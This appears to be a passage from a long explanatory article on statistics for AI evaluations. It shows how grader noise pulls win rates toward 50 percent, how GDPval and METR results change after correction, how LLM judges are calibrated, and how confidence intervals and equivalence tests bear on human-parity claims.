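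The correction is undefined when J is zero. This happens when a check never raises an alarm, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes such a case for an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the AI judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the developers had not connected its quality scores to the check. They needed to change the software because a statistical correction could not fix the missing connection.

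### GDPval's scores after correction

GDPval's agreement rate of 70.8 percent implies an attenuation factor of about 0.645 if graders have the same flip rate on every comparison. GPT-5's win rate of 39.0 percent then becomes

0.50 + (0.390 − 0.50)/0.645 = 0.50 − 0.17 = 0.33

The same calculation for GPT-4o, which won 12.5 percent, gives

0.50 + (0.125 − 0.50)/0.645 = 0.50 − 0.58 = −0.08

A system can't win −8 percent of its comparisons, so graders must have made fewer mistakes on GPT-4o's work than this factor implies.

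The quality-gap model allows for this, because its graders mostly misjudge close pairs. The size of their error also has to match the agreement rate. If the spread of real quality differences is t and the spread of grader error is s, the differences that two graders perceive have a correlation of t²/(t² + s²). For two evenly matched sides, the graders agree with probability 1/2 + arcsin(correlation)/π. An agreement rate of 0.708 gives a correlation of 0.61, so s is about 0.8 times t.

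To correct a score, testers convert it to standard deviations on the normal curve, multiply by √(1 + 0.8²), or about 1.28, and convert back. GPT-5's 39.0 percent corresponds to −0.28 standard deviations, which becomes −0.36, or about 36 percent. GPT-4o's 12.5 percent corresponds to −1.15, which becomes −1.47, or about 7 percent.

| Model | Published score | Corrected, constant flip rate | Corrected, quality-gap model |
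|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | −8% | 7% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 18% | 24% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 27% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 33% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | 46% | 47% |

Assuming one flip rate for all models overcorrects the win rates of the weak ones. The error is obvious for GPT-4o, but o4-mini's corrected rate of 18 percent may be too low for the same reason, though it looks plausible. The quality-gap model also better fits how often graders agree. With a single setting for grader error, it predicts that two graders would agree on about 72 percent of GPT-5's comparisons and about 86 percent of GPT-4o's. A constant flip rate predicts the same agreement for both, but Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed most on the least capable models.

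The second column of corrections is still only a rough guide. The 70.8 percent average includes weak models, on which graders agree more, so graders probably made slightly more errors on GPT-5's work than assumed here, which would lower its figure by a point or so. Other patterns of error would change the figure much more. For example, if graders were always right on 42 percent of pairs and guessed at random on the rest, and GPT-5 deserved to win the same share of both kinds of pair, its true win rate would be about 24 percent. None of these corrections would remove any grader bias.

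Ties add a few more percentage points of uncertainty. The corrections assume that a tie counts as half a win, but it's unclear how the paper counted ties in GPT-5's 39.0 percent. If the figure counts ties as full wins, as OpenAI's later numbers suggest, the half-tie score is about 37 percent and the constant-flip correction gives 30 percent. If it counts only outright wins, and 3.3 percent of comparisons were ties, the half-tie score is about 41 percent and the correction gives just over 35 percent.

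The correction raises win rates above 50 percent. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored about 60 percent with ties counted as half. If its graders agreed with each other as often as the earlier graders did, and their noise was balanced, its true win rate would be near 66 percent.

### How much time the model saves

Patwardhan and colleagues also used the win rate to estimate how much time AI could save. In their simplest scenario, a professional asks the model to do a task, reviews the result and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task by hand. The expected time is

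model's time + review time + (1 − w) × time to do the task by hand

A professional needs 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review one. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than a person, so it needed about 4.5 minutes. With a win rate of 39 percent, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes. Dividing 404 by 360 gives the paper's 1.12-fold speed-up. With a win rate of 33 percent, the expected time rises to 384 minutes, the speed-up falls to 1.05, and the saving per task drops from about 44 minutes to 20.

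A small correction to the win rate can remove more than half of the net time saving, because reviewing the model's output already uses up most of the time it saves. The model has to succeed about 28 percent of the time to break even. With the constant-flip correction, the paper's 1.08-fold speed-up for o3 would fall to 0.99, so using the model would take slightly longer than not using it. With the quality-gap correction, the speed-up would be 1.04, so o3 would still save a little time.

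The corrected win rate may not be the right one to use in this formula, because a professional who reviews AI work makes mistakes too. If she errs as often as GDPval's graders and applies the same standard, she will accept 39 percent of GPT-5's work, not 33 percent, and finish 1.12 times faster, but the quality of what she sends out will suffer. With a flip rate of 0.18 and a true win rate of 33 percent, she would correctly approve about 27 of every 100 deliverables, approve 12 more by mistake, and redo about 6 that were fine. The uncorrected rate is therefore the better forecast of her working hours, while the corrected one better predicts how often the model's work beats what she would have produced.

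A professional's standard for accepting a draft will probably matter more than her mistakes in judging it. GDPval's graders compared the model's work with a finished human deliverable, but a professional deciding whether to use a draft has no such deliverable and only needs the draft to be good enough. When other experts re-rated GPT-5's losses, they called its work bad or catastrophic in only about 29 percent of ratings. If she rejected only that work, she would redo about 18 percent of tasks (29 percent of the 61 percent that GPT-5 lost), and the speed-up would be about 2.2.

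That calculation assumes she catches every bad deliverable. About 3 percent of the ratings were for catastrophic failures, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their analysis leaves out the cost of such mistakes, and a single mistake of this kind could easily outweigh the time saved on many other tasks.

### METR's human baseline

Another way to allow for imperfect graders is to have them also judge human work that has already passed a real test, then divide the AI system's score by the human work's score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this in March 2026 when it studied whether code that passes automated tests would satisfy the people who maintain the software.

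The code came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems that uses automated tests to check whether a fix works. METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects that together supplied 95 of the problems. They reviewed 296 AI-written code changes from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally accepted. METR didn't tell the maintainers which changes came from AI.

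The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human changes, although the project had previously accepted all of them. Many of the rejected changes were close to acceptable. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes about 90 percent of the way to acceptable.

METR divided every AI score by this 68 percent, so if the maintainers accepted 34 percent of a model's changes, its adjusted score was 50 percent. Code that failed the automated tests counted as rejected without review. After the adjustment, the models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests, and METR concluded that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The comparison put the AI systems at a disadvantage because each had one attempt, while human developers usually get feedback and revise. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so later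 ones may do better.

METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the 68 percent. With 47 changes, its standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32/47), or about 6.8 points, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 55 to 81 percent. Even if a raw score of 34 percent were exact, the adjusted score could be anywhere from 34/81 to 34/55, or roughly 42 to 62 percent.

METR's main finding, that the maintainers were stricter than the tests, holds whether the baseline is 55 or 81 percent. METR also reports the average gap without the adjustment, 34.9 points, and the two gaps together imply that the models averaged about 58 percent on the tests and 23 percent with the maintainers. With those averages, a baseline of 55 percent would shrink the adjusted gap to about 16 points, and a baseline of 81 percent would widen it to about 30. METR's other result, that the maintainers' scores rose more slowly over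 time than the test scores, is weaker. The difference was 15.5 points a year before the adjustment and 9.6 after it, and METR treats it as only suggestive.

Dividing by a baseline is a special case of the Rogan-Gladen correction. If maintainers accept no bad changes (q0 = 1) and 68 percent of good ones (q1 = 0.68), the formula reduces to p = w/0.68. So METR's ratio corrects for good work that maintainers reject but not for bad work that they accept. If they accepted 10 percent of bad changes, a raw acceptance rate of 34 percent would be corrected to (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.90 + 0.68 − 1), or 41 percent, instead of the 50 percent that METR's ratio gives.

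Random mistakes in both directions can therefore make the weaker side look better than it is. Suppose 30 percent of an AI system's changes and all of the human ones deserve acceptance, and maintainers get a fifth of their verdicts wrong at random. They would accept 38 percent of the AI system's changes and 80 percent of the human ones, a ratio of 47.5 percent instead of the correct 30 percent. If they decided every verdict by coin toss, the ratio would be 100 percent, which would look like parity.

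METR has a little evidence that its maintainers rarely accepted bad code. The maintainers reviewed 31 AI-written changes that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 problems, and found an acceptable change for only one problem. If they wrongly accepted bad code about 4 percent of the time, correcting for this would raise the raw 34 percent to 47 percent, close to METR's 50 percent. But METR didn't choose those 31 changes at random, and bad code that passes the tests is probably harder to spot than bad code that fails them.

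Maintainers might also have accepted the human changes more readily for reasons unrelated to quality. Those changes are already part of the public projects, and METR acknowledges that a maintainer could have recognised some. Such recognition would have raised the baseline and made the AI systems look worse than they were.

### Correcting AI judges with a few human verdicts

Most of the recent work on correcting win rates concerns AI judges, which can grade thousands of comparisons at low cost but make many mistakes. Researchers typically have people grade a small share of the comparisons, called a calibration set, and use it to measure the AI judge's errors.

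Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate q0 and q1 from the calibration set and put them into the Rogan-Gladen formula. They tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as the calibration set. The judge's raw win rates were noticeably off for all six models, and the correction removed most of the error on average. The 95 percent intervals contained the true win rate at least 95 percent of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

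Gao and colleagues use the same formula but carry the uncertainty in each input through the calculation. For example, if an AI judge recognised 45 of 50 wins that an AI system deserved, its q1 could be 0.90, but anything from about 0.79 to 0.96 is plausible. Their first method, Bayesian Win Rate Sampling, draws a plausible value for each of q1, q0 and w, computes p, and repeats this 10,000 times for each judge. The estimate is the average or most common value of p. Their second method, a Bayesian version of the Dawid-Skene approach, compares several AI judges with one another and can work without any human verdicts.

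Both methods brought the estimates closer to the human win rate on six datasets of stories, summaries and answers to instructions. Three of the datasets didn't record which system wrote each answer. For these, the researchers invented two systems and assigned 80 percent of the preferred answers to one of them, so part of the evidence comes from artificial comparisons with a known win rate.

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids dividing by J. Suppose an AI judge gives an AI system the win in 60 percent of 2,000 comparisons. On another 200 comparisons that people also graded, the judge gives it the win in 62 percent and the people in 51 percent. The judge's rate was 11 points too high on those 200, so the method subtracts 11 from 60 and estimates a win rate of 49 percent.

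A later version, PPI++, starts from the human figure and adjusts it by a weighted share of the difference between the judge's scores on the large and small sets. The judge scored the AI system 2 points lower on the large set, so a weight of 1 would lower the human figure from 51 percent to 49. A weight of 0.5 would lower it to 50, and a weight of 0 would leave it at 51. PPI++ uses the weight that gives the smallest expected margin of error, so a judge whose scores are close to random gets a weight near 0 and has little effect on the estimate.

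Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also show that PPI++ does as well as maximum likelihood, which finds the win rate and error rates that best explain all the verdicts together. Their test used Chatbot Arena votes on Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. These are the widths of the 90 percent intervals:

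| Method | Width of interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 points |
| PPI++ and maximum likelihood | 27 to 30 points |

An interval 96 points wide rules out almost no win rates. But even the best methods gained little here. Each calibration set had only 41 to 49 human votes, which alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide if the two sides were evenly matched. The AI judges were so weak that their verdicts seem to have added nothing.

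Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking when a fixed number of human verdicts is better used to calibrate an AI judge than to estimate the win rate directly. If the judge is equally accurate on wins and losses, their formula favours calibration only when the judge is right at least 85 percent of the time. This holds even if the judge can grade an unlimited number of comparisons and the true win rate is 50 percent, the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

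GDPval's automated grader falls well short of this, since it agreed with the experts only 66 percent of the time. PPI++ would make better use of its grades, but even an unlimited supply of them would narrow the margin of error around the human result by only about 5 percent when the two sides are evenly matched.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to get more from a small calibration set by adding limits to maximum likelihood estimation. They use the human verdicts to work out a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then find the most likely fit to the data within those ranges. This prevents a few odd verdicts from producing implausibly high or low error rates. The limits reduce random variation in the estimate but bias it if the true error rates lie outside the ranges. This tradeoff is worthwhile when human verdicts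 are scarce, but not when they are plentiful.

They tested the method on toxic comments and unsafe AI answers, estimating a failure rate instead of a win rate. It reduced average squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with methods such as PPI++, or typical error by about 5 percent. A second version, which groups items by how confident the judge is and estimates error rates separately for each group, reduced squared error by up to about 30 percent, or typical error by about 16 percent. The larger gain makes sense if AI judges, like human graders, make more of their mistakes on close calls.

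All these methods, except the version of Dawid-Skene that uses no human verdicts, treat the human verdicts as correct. They can turn an AI judge's win rate into an estimate of the win rate human graders would have given, but they can't remove the human graders' noise. A perfect correction of GDPval's automated grader would give GPT-5 the experts' 39 percent, not 33 or 36. To get closer to the true win rate, testers would need a calibration set with better verdicts than ordinary graders provide, such as those of a panel that had a full day for each pair.

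### Reusing one calibration set

Human verdicts are expensive, so testers want to calibrate a judge once and use the result for every new model. Lee and colleagues argue that Rogan-Gladen makes this possible because q0 and q1 describe the judge, not the model's win rate. In the example where q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.6, the judge reports a 60 percent win rate for a system whose true rate is 40 percent, and 80 percent for one whose true rate is 80 percent. Rogan-Gladen would recover both true rates, but prediction-powered inference calibrated on the first system would subtract 20 points from the second system's rate and wrongly put it at 60 percent.

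This correction works only if the judge makes the same mistakes at the same rates on every model's work. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, argues that testers shouldn't assume this. Suppose two AI systems each deserve to win 70 percent of comparisons. The judge is right on 65 percent of the first system's comparisons and 80 percent of the second's, so their raw scores are 56 and 62 percent. If testers calibrate on the first system and apply the result to both, the first gets the correct 70 percent, but the second gets (0.62 + 0.65 − 1)/0.3, or 90 percent, so the false gap between them grows from 6 points to 20.

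Fiedler found the same problem in real data. The test used two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with known answers, and two AI judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. The models under test were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate, but both judges were much worse at assessing its answers than Qwen's. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead in biology:

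| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration set | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, a calibration set for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, a calibration set for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse, and the true value fell well outside its 95 percent intervals. Separate calibration sets avoided this confident error, but with Mistral Large the Rogan-Gladen interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead. In mathematics, the two models were almost exactly level and the judges seemed about equally accurate on both, yet the shared correction put Gemma behind by 6 to 9 points.

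Fiedler recommends that testers report J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before they trust a shared correction. A large difference is a clear warning, but the mathematics result shows that a small one doesn't guarantee that the correction is safe when two models are close.

The two papers differ on how often a judge's error rates stay the same from one model to the next, not on the mathematics, and the other evidence mostly favours Fiedler. In Chen and colleagues' data, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified 74 percent of Claude Opus 4's losses to Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50 percent to Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 percent to Qwen3-235B. Each figure comes from a few dozen votes, so some of the variation is due to chance. GDPval's automated grader likewise agreed less with the experts on work by capable OpenAI models.

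Using one flip rate for every model on GDPval is also a form of shared calibration, and GPT-4o's −8 percent results from a shared rate that doesn't fit. Testers who want to reuse a calibration set should have people grade at least a sample of each new model's work to check that the judge's error rates haven't changed. As Fiedler points out, this reduces the saving from reuse.

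## Confidence intervals on small task sets, and what a parity claim needs

If OpenAI had chosen a different set of 220 tasks for GDPval's public set, every model would have scored somewhat differently. A confidence interval shows how far luck in the choice of tasks could have moved a score. Testers usually report a 95 percent interval, calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95 percent of repeated tests.

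*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate confidence intervals for AI tests. It treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary set, and the interval is for the AI system's average score on that larger set. For GDPval, the larger set would be all the tasks that the same experts and reviewers might have produced. That set is narrower than professional work in general, because Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people.

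The interval is also for the observed win rate, w, which the same kind of graders would give on the larger set. It makes no allowance for the pull toward 50 percent. Take the earlier example, in which grader noise turns a true win rate of 30 percent into an observed rate of 38 percent on average:

| Independent comparisons | Typical 95% interval | How often the interval contains the true 30% |
|---|---|---|
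| 30 | 21% to 55% | 87% of the time |
| 220 | 32% to 44% | 28% of the time |
| 1,000 | 35% to 41% | Less than 0.1% of the time |

The smallest test's interval is the most likely to contain the correct value, but only because it is so wide. The largest test produces a narrow interval around an incorrect value.

### Standard and Wilson intervals

The standard 95 percent interval for a win rate w from n independent comparisons is

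w ± 1.96 × √(w(1 − w)/n)

At an observed rate of 50 percent, this gives about 7 points either side for 220 comparisons and 18 points for 30.

The formula is unreliable on very small tests. An AI system that wins two comparisons out of five gets an interval from −3 to 83 percent. One that loses all five gets an interval from 0 to 0 percent, even though five losses don't prove that it can never win. The formula uses the observed win rate to estimate the role of chance, and after only five comparisons that rate may be far off.

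The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this. It includes every possible rate r for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n). Solving for r gives

(w + z²/2n ± z√(w(1 − w)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. The middle of the interval is roughly the score the AI system would have after two extra wins and two extra losses, which pulls extreme results inward.

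| Result | Standard interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 wins in 5 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 43% |
| 2 wins in 5 | −3% to 83% | 12% to 77% |
| 15 wins in 30 | 32% to 68% | 33% to 67% |
| 110 wins in 220 | 43% to 57% | 43% to 57% |

The standard interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which implies that the average of a large sample roughly follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well the interval works on small samples. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 100 percent and simulated 200 tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for each rate. Even with 100 questions, the standard 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time.

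Wilson intervals did well at every size, as did a simple Bayesian method that initially treats all success rates as equally likely. For two wins in five, the Bayesian interval is 12 to 78 percent, almost the same as Wilson's.

Miller recommends the standard formula, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works for tests with thousands of questions. They decline to name a minimum size, but GDPval's 220 public tasks are close to the "few hundred" in their full title. Near parity, though, the choice of formula matters less than their average suggests. If the true rate is 50 percent, the standard 95 percent interval from 100 independent comparisons contains it about 94 percent of the time. For a parity claim based on all 220 tasks, the bigger problem is that the comparisons aren't independent.

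### Nine grades on one task

In GDPval, a model's nine grades for each task are not independent, because they share one request and one human deliverable. If the professional did a poor job on that task, the model will probably win most of the nine. The margin of error around a score of 50 percent is therefore larger than the 2.2 points it would be if all 1,980 grades per model were independent.

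This dependence is called clustering. If each task has m grades and any two of them have a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho), clustering multiplies the variance of the score by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With a correlation of 1, nine grades give no more information than one. If the correlation is 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.4 = 4.2, so the 1,980 grades are equivalent to about 470 independent ones. The margin of error grows by a factor of √4.2, or about 2.05, from 2.2 points to 4.5.

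A correlation of 0.4 is plausible but probably a little high. Near parity, the correlation between two graders' verdicts is about 2a − 1, where a is their agreement rate, so GDPval's 70.8 percent agreement implies 0.42. But that figure is for graders who judged the same attempt, and each model made three attempts at every task. The margin would be 3.0 points if grades on different attempts were uncorrelated, and 4.6 points if they were as correlated as grades on the same attempt. It could be wider still if one grader judged many tasks or one expert wrote several of an occupation's tasks.

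Testers can allow for clustering without estimating ρ. They average the nine grades on each task, then calculate the standard error from the 220 averages. When every task has the same number of grades, this is essentially the clustered standard error that Miller recommends. Miller calculated it for Anthropic models on three tests:

- On DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage of text, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.
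- On MGSM, which repeats each math problem in several languages, it was 1.9 times as large.
- On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.1 times as large.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how clustering affects scores on GSM-Symbolic, a test that uses templates to create many variants of each math problem. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from only 10 templates, it was 9.2 points. With 10 templates, 95 percent confidence intervals that ignored the shared templates contained the right score only 51 percent of the time.

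Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. Qiu also examined SWE-bench Verified, whose coding tasks come from 12 software projects. Results within a project had a typical correlation of only about 0.04, but scores on a 40-task test drawn from two projects had a standard deviation about 25 percent larger than scores on 40 tasks chosen at random.

### What a bootstrap measures

Many researchers calculate intervals with a bootstrap. A computer draws a random sample from the test's data, with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the score, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. The meaning of this range depends on what the computer resamples.

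Suppose all nine graders prefer the AI system's work on 110 tasks and the professional's on the other 110. Resampling only the grades within each task gives a score of exactly 50 percent every time, so the interval has no width. Resampling whole tasks gives an interval of about 7 points either side. A claim about a profession needs the second interval, because it shows how much the score might change with different tasks. The first shows only how much it might change with different graders on the same tasks.

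Patwardhan and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for GDPval's agreement figures by resampling the grades on each deliverable while keeping the deliverables fixed. Those intervals therefore don't include the variation that comes from which tasks were in the test. In the text of the paper, they don't describe how to calculate an interval for the win rates, and they give Claude Opus 4.1's figure of 47.6 percent without a margin of error.

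With a correlation of 0.4 between grades, resampling only the grades on each attempt would give that score a margin of about 1.4 points, for a range of 46 to 49 percent. Even as a measure of grading luck, this is slightly too narrow, because three grades per attempt don't show the full spread. Resampling tasks would give a margin of about 4.5 points, for a range of 43 to 52 percent. So Claude would probably still be slightly behind if new graders judged the same attempts at these tasks, but it might come out ahead on a new set of tasks.

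Fiedler advises researchers to resample whatever unit matches the design of the test. For GDPval, that unit is the task, with its nine grades kept together. But this works poorly when there are few units. In Qiu's experiments, a bootstrap that resampled whole templates produced 95 percent intervals that contained the true value 85 percent of the time with 10 templates. On SWE-bench Verified, the intervals from resampling whole projects contained the true value 53 percent of the time with two projects and never with one.

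Bowyer and colleagues found a similar problem with clustered standard errors on small tests. Among the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters was reliable at every test size. Qiu addresses the problem by estimating the correlation from other data, such as earlier systems' results on the same test, and using the design effect to widen the ordinary interval. For scores based on average success per attempt, this brought coverage back to between 93 and 98 percent.

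### Single occupations

GDPval's public set has only five tasks per occupation, so a claim about lawyers or nurses rests on five requests and five human deliverables. With one verdict per task, two wins in five would be compatible with a win rate anywhere from 12 to 77 percent. GDPval's nine grades per task help only a little. With a correlation of 0.4 between grades on the same task, the 45 grades for an occupation are worth about 11 independent ones. For a score of 50 percent, the Wilson interval is then roughly 24 to 76 percent.

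That is too wide to support a claim of parity in any one occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues nonetheless describe several models as near parity with human experts in some occupations. Agreement between the models is weak support for this claim, because they all competed against the same five human deliverables. If those five were below the profession's usual standard, every model would look good.

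Some occupations will also score near 50 percent by chance. If a model's long-run score were 35 percent in all 44 occupations, with the same correlation, about seven would still score between 45 and 55 percent. It would be wrong to conclude that AI had caught up with human experts in those seven.

Results for whole sectors have narrower margins of error, but the margins are still wide. Patwardhan and colleagues single out government, retail trade and wholesale trade as sectors where the strongest models approach parity. These sectors have 20 to 25 public tasks each, which gives a margin of about 13 to 15 points.

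If one model scores 47 percent and another 45, each with a margin of 4.5 points, only the first model's interval includes 50, but this doesn't show that the first model is better. Miller recommends calculating the difference between the two models on each task and finding a margin for the average difference. A weak human deliverable helps both models, so some of the luck cancels out. If the models' task scores had a correlation of 0.5, the margin for the difference would be about 4.5 points, compared with 6.4 if testers treated the scores as independent. The 2-point gap is well within both margins.

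### The interval after correction

Correcting a win rate for noise widens its confidence interval, because the correction divides both the distance from 50 percent and the margin of error by the attenuation factor. With GDPval's factor of about 0.65, a margin of 4.5 points becomes about 7. The interval around GPT-5's corrected win rate of 33 percent is then about 26 to 40 percent.

Since the gap and the margin grow in proportion, the correction alone can't change whether an interval includes 50 percent. Claude Opus 4.1's interval includes 50 percent both before and after the correction.

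The 7 points assume that testers know the graders' error rates exactly. Lee and colleagues add the uncertainty in those rates. If testers estimate q0 from m0 control comparisons that the AI system deserved to lose, and q1 from m1 that it deserved to win, the variance of the corrected win rate, p, is approximately

[w(1 − w)/n + (1 − p)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + p² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

When grades are clustered, n should be the equivalent number of independent grades, which is about 470 for GDPval. If the AI system scores 50 percent and graders were right on 82 of 100 control comparisons of each kind, the margin of error is about 11 points. It would be about 7 if the graders' accuracy were known exactly.

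The extra width of the interval at 50 percent comes from not knowing whether graders err equally often in both directions. With a hundred comparisons of each kind, testers can't rule out that graders somewhat favour one side, and even a small imbalance would move the corrected rate away from 50. If testers could assume the errors were balanced, uncertainty about the flip rate would not widen the interval at 50 percent, because the correction leaves that score unchanged whatever the flip rate is.

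### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

A confidence interval that includes 50 percent is compatible with parity, but also with every other value inside it. Two wins in five comparisons would pass a test that requires only such an interval, as would almost any result from a small enough study. Microsoft's 2018 translation study nevertheless used this test to define human parity.

Suppose an AI system's work is better than the expert's in 35 percent of comparisons, and a test has 30 comparisons. With perfect graders, the 95 percent confidence interval for the system's win rate would include 50 percent in about 64 percent of such tests. If graders got a fifth of their verdicts wrong, that share would rise to about 85 percent. Microsoft's definition therefore makes it easier for a company to claim parity when the test is small and the graders make more errors.

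### Equivalence testing

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of parity. Testers first choose a margin, which is the largest difference they will treat as unimportant. With a margin of 10 percentage points, they would accept any true win rate between 40 and 60 percent as close enough to parity. That margin is fairly generous, since at 40 percent the professional wins three comparisons for every two that the AI system wins. Testers should choose the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick one that the results satisfy.

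They then calculate a 90 percent interval and declare equivalence only if all of it is inside the margin. This amounts to two tests, one to rule out a win rate below 40 percent and one to rule out a rate above 60, each with a 5 percent risk of error. Because the true rate can't be below 40 and above 60 at once, the overall risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is also about 5 percent. Under this rule, a small task set makes it harder for the company to claim equivalence, because a wide interval won't fit inside the margin. The 90 percent Wilson interval for 15 wins in 30 runs from about 36 to 64 percent, so the company couldn't declare equivalence even with an exact tie.

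With GDPval's 1,980 grades and a correlation of 0.4, the 90 percent interval extends about 3.8 points either side of the score. An AI system would have to score between 43.8 and 56.2 percent to show parity within a 10-point margin.

Grader noise makes it much easier for a weaker AI system to pass. If the attenuation factor is 0.65, a system with a true win rate of 40 percent will score 43.5 percent on average, just below the 43.8 percent it needs. It would pass about 45 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Adding tasks increases this error, because the confidence interval narrows around a score that noise has pulled toward 50 percent. In a very large test, any system with a true win rate above about 35 percent would almost certainly pass, so the 10-point margin would in practice be about 15 points.

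To prevent this, testers have to shrink the margin by the same factor as the noise shrinks the gap. A true margin of 10 points becomes an observed margin of 6.5, so the whole interval has to fall between 43.5 and 56.5 percent. The AI system then needs a score between 47.3 and 52.7 percent. Testers can instead keep the 10-point margin and correct the score and its interval for noise, which gives the same answer.

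How much to shrink the margin is uncertain, because GDPval's attenuation factor near parity could be as low as 0.42 or as high as 0.78, depending on which pairs graders misjudge. A 10-point margin would therefore shrink to 4.2 or 7.8 points. At 4.2 points, a test of this size could hardly ever establish parity, because the AI system would have to score within half a point of 50 percent.

Whether Claude Opus 4.1 passes depends on both the margin and the treatment of ties. Its 90 percent interval would be about 43.8 to 51.4 percent, which passes easily with an unadjusted 10-point margin and only just passes with the 6.5-point one. But its score of 47.6 percent counts ties as wins. If 3 percent of its comparisons were ties, similar to the share in OpenAI's later figures for GPT-5, counting ties as half would lower the score to about 46 percent. The interval would then start at about 42 percent,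 and the model would fail with the 6.5-point margin. Patwardhan and colleagues said only that the best models were approaching parity, which these figures support better than a claim that the models had reached it.

A company that wants to show its AI system is at least as good as professionals needs only the lower limit of the confidence interval. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored about 60 percent, counting ties as half a win. If OpenAI collected as many grades for it as for the earlier models, the lower limit would be well above 50 percent, so the model would pass with any margin. However, neither the interval nor the margin accounts for grader bias.

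## How many graders and how many tasks

Testers with a fixed budget can buy more tasks or more graders for each task. Both narrow the margin of error, but not equally. Suppose a test has n tasks, one AI output per task and k graders for each output. The variance of the observed win rate is

variance = (B + W/k)/n

B is the variance between tasks in the AI system's chance of winning a verdict. W is the variance between graders of the same task. Adding graders reduces only the effect of W, while adding tasks reduces the effect of both.

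GDPval's 70.8 percent agreement rate gives rough values for B and W. If a verdict counts as 1 when the AI system wins and 0 when it loses, ignoring ties, then the variance of a single verdict near parity is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This variance is the sum of B and W. Two graders of the same task disagree 29.2 percent of the time, and W is half that rate, so W is 0.146 and B is 0.104.

A margin of error of ±5 points requires a variance of (0.05/1.96)², or about 0.00065. That takes about 384 tasks with one grader each, or 235 tasks with three graders each, which raises the number of grades from 384 to 705. Even with unlimited graders per task, the test would need about 160 tasks.

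If the total number of grades is fixed at N, n is N/k and the variance is (kB + W)/N, which grows with k. For example, 660 grades give a margin of 3.8 points when spread over 660 tasks, 5.2 points over 220 tasks and 8.3 points over 66. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) proves the same result for average scores in general.

### Several outputs for each task

GDPval collected three outputs per task from each model. B then has two parts, T for differences between tasks and O for differences between outputs on the same task. With r outputs per task and k graders for each output, the formula becomes

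variance = (T + O/r + W/(rk))/n

Extra outputs are cheap, since the cost figures in Patwardhan and colleagues imply that GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per task on average. Testers who can afford nine grades per task can therefore generate nine outputs and grade each once, which would give a smaller margin than grading three outputs three times each. If T and O were equal, the margin on 220 tasks would fall from 3.9 to 3.6 points.

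The disadvantage is that no two graders would judge the same output, so testers couldn't use disagreements between graders to estimate the flip rate. Those disagreements would mix grading errors with real differences between outputs. A sensible compromise is to give most outputs one grader and a random sample two.
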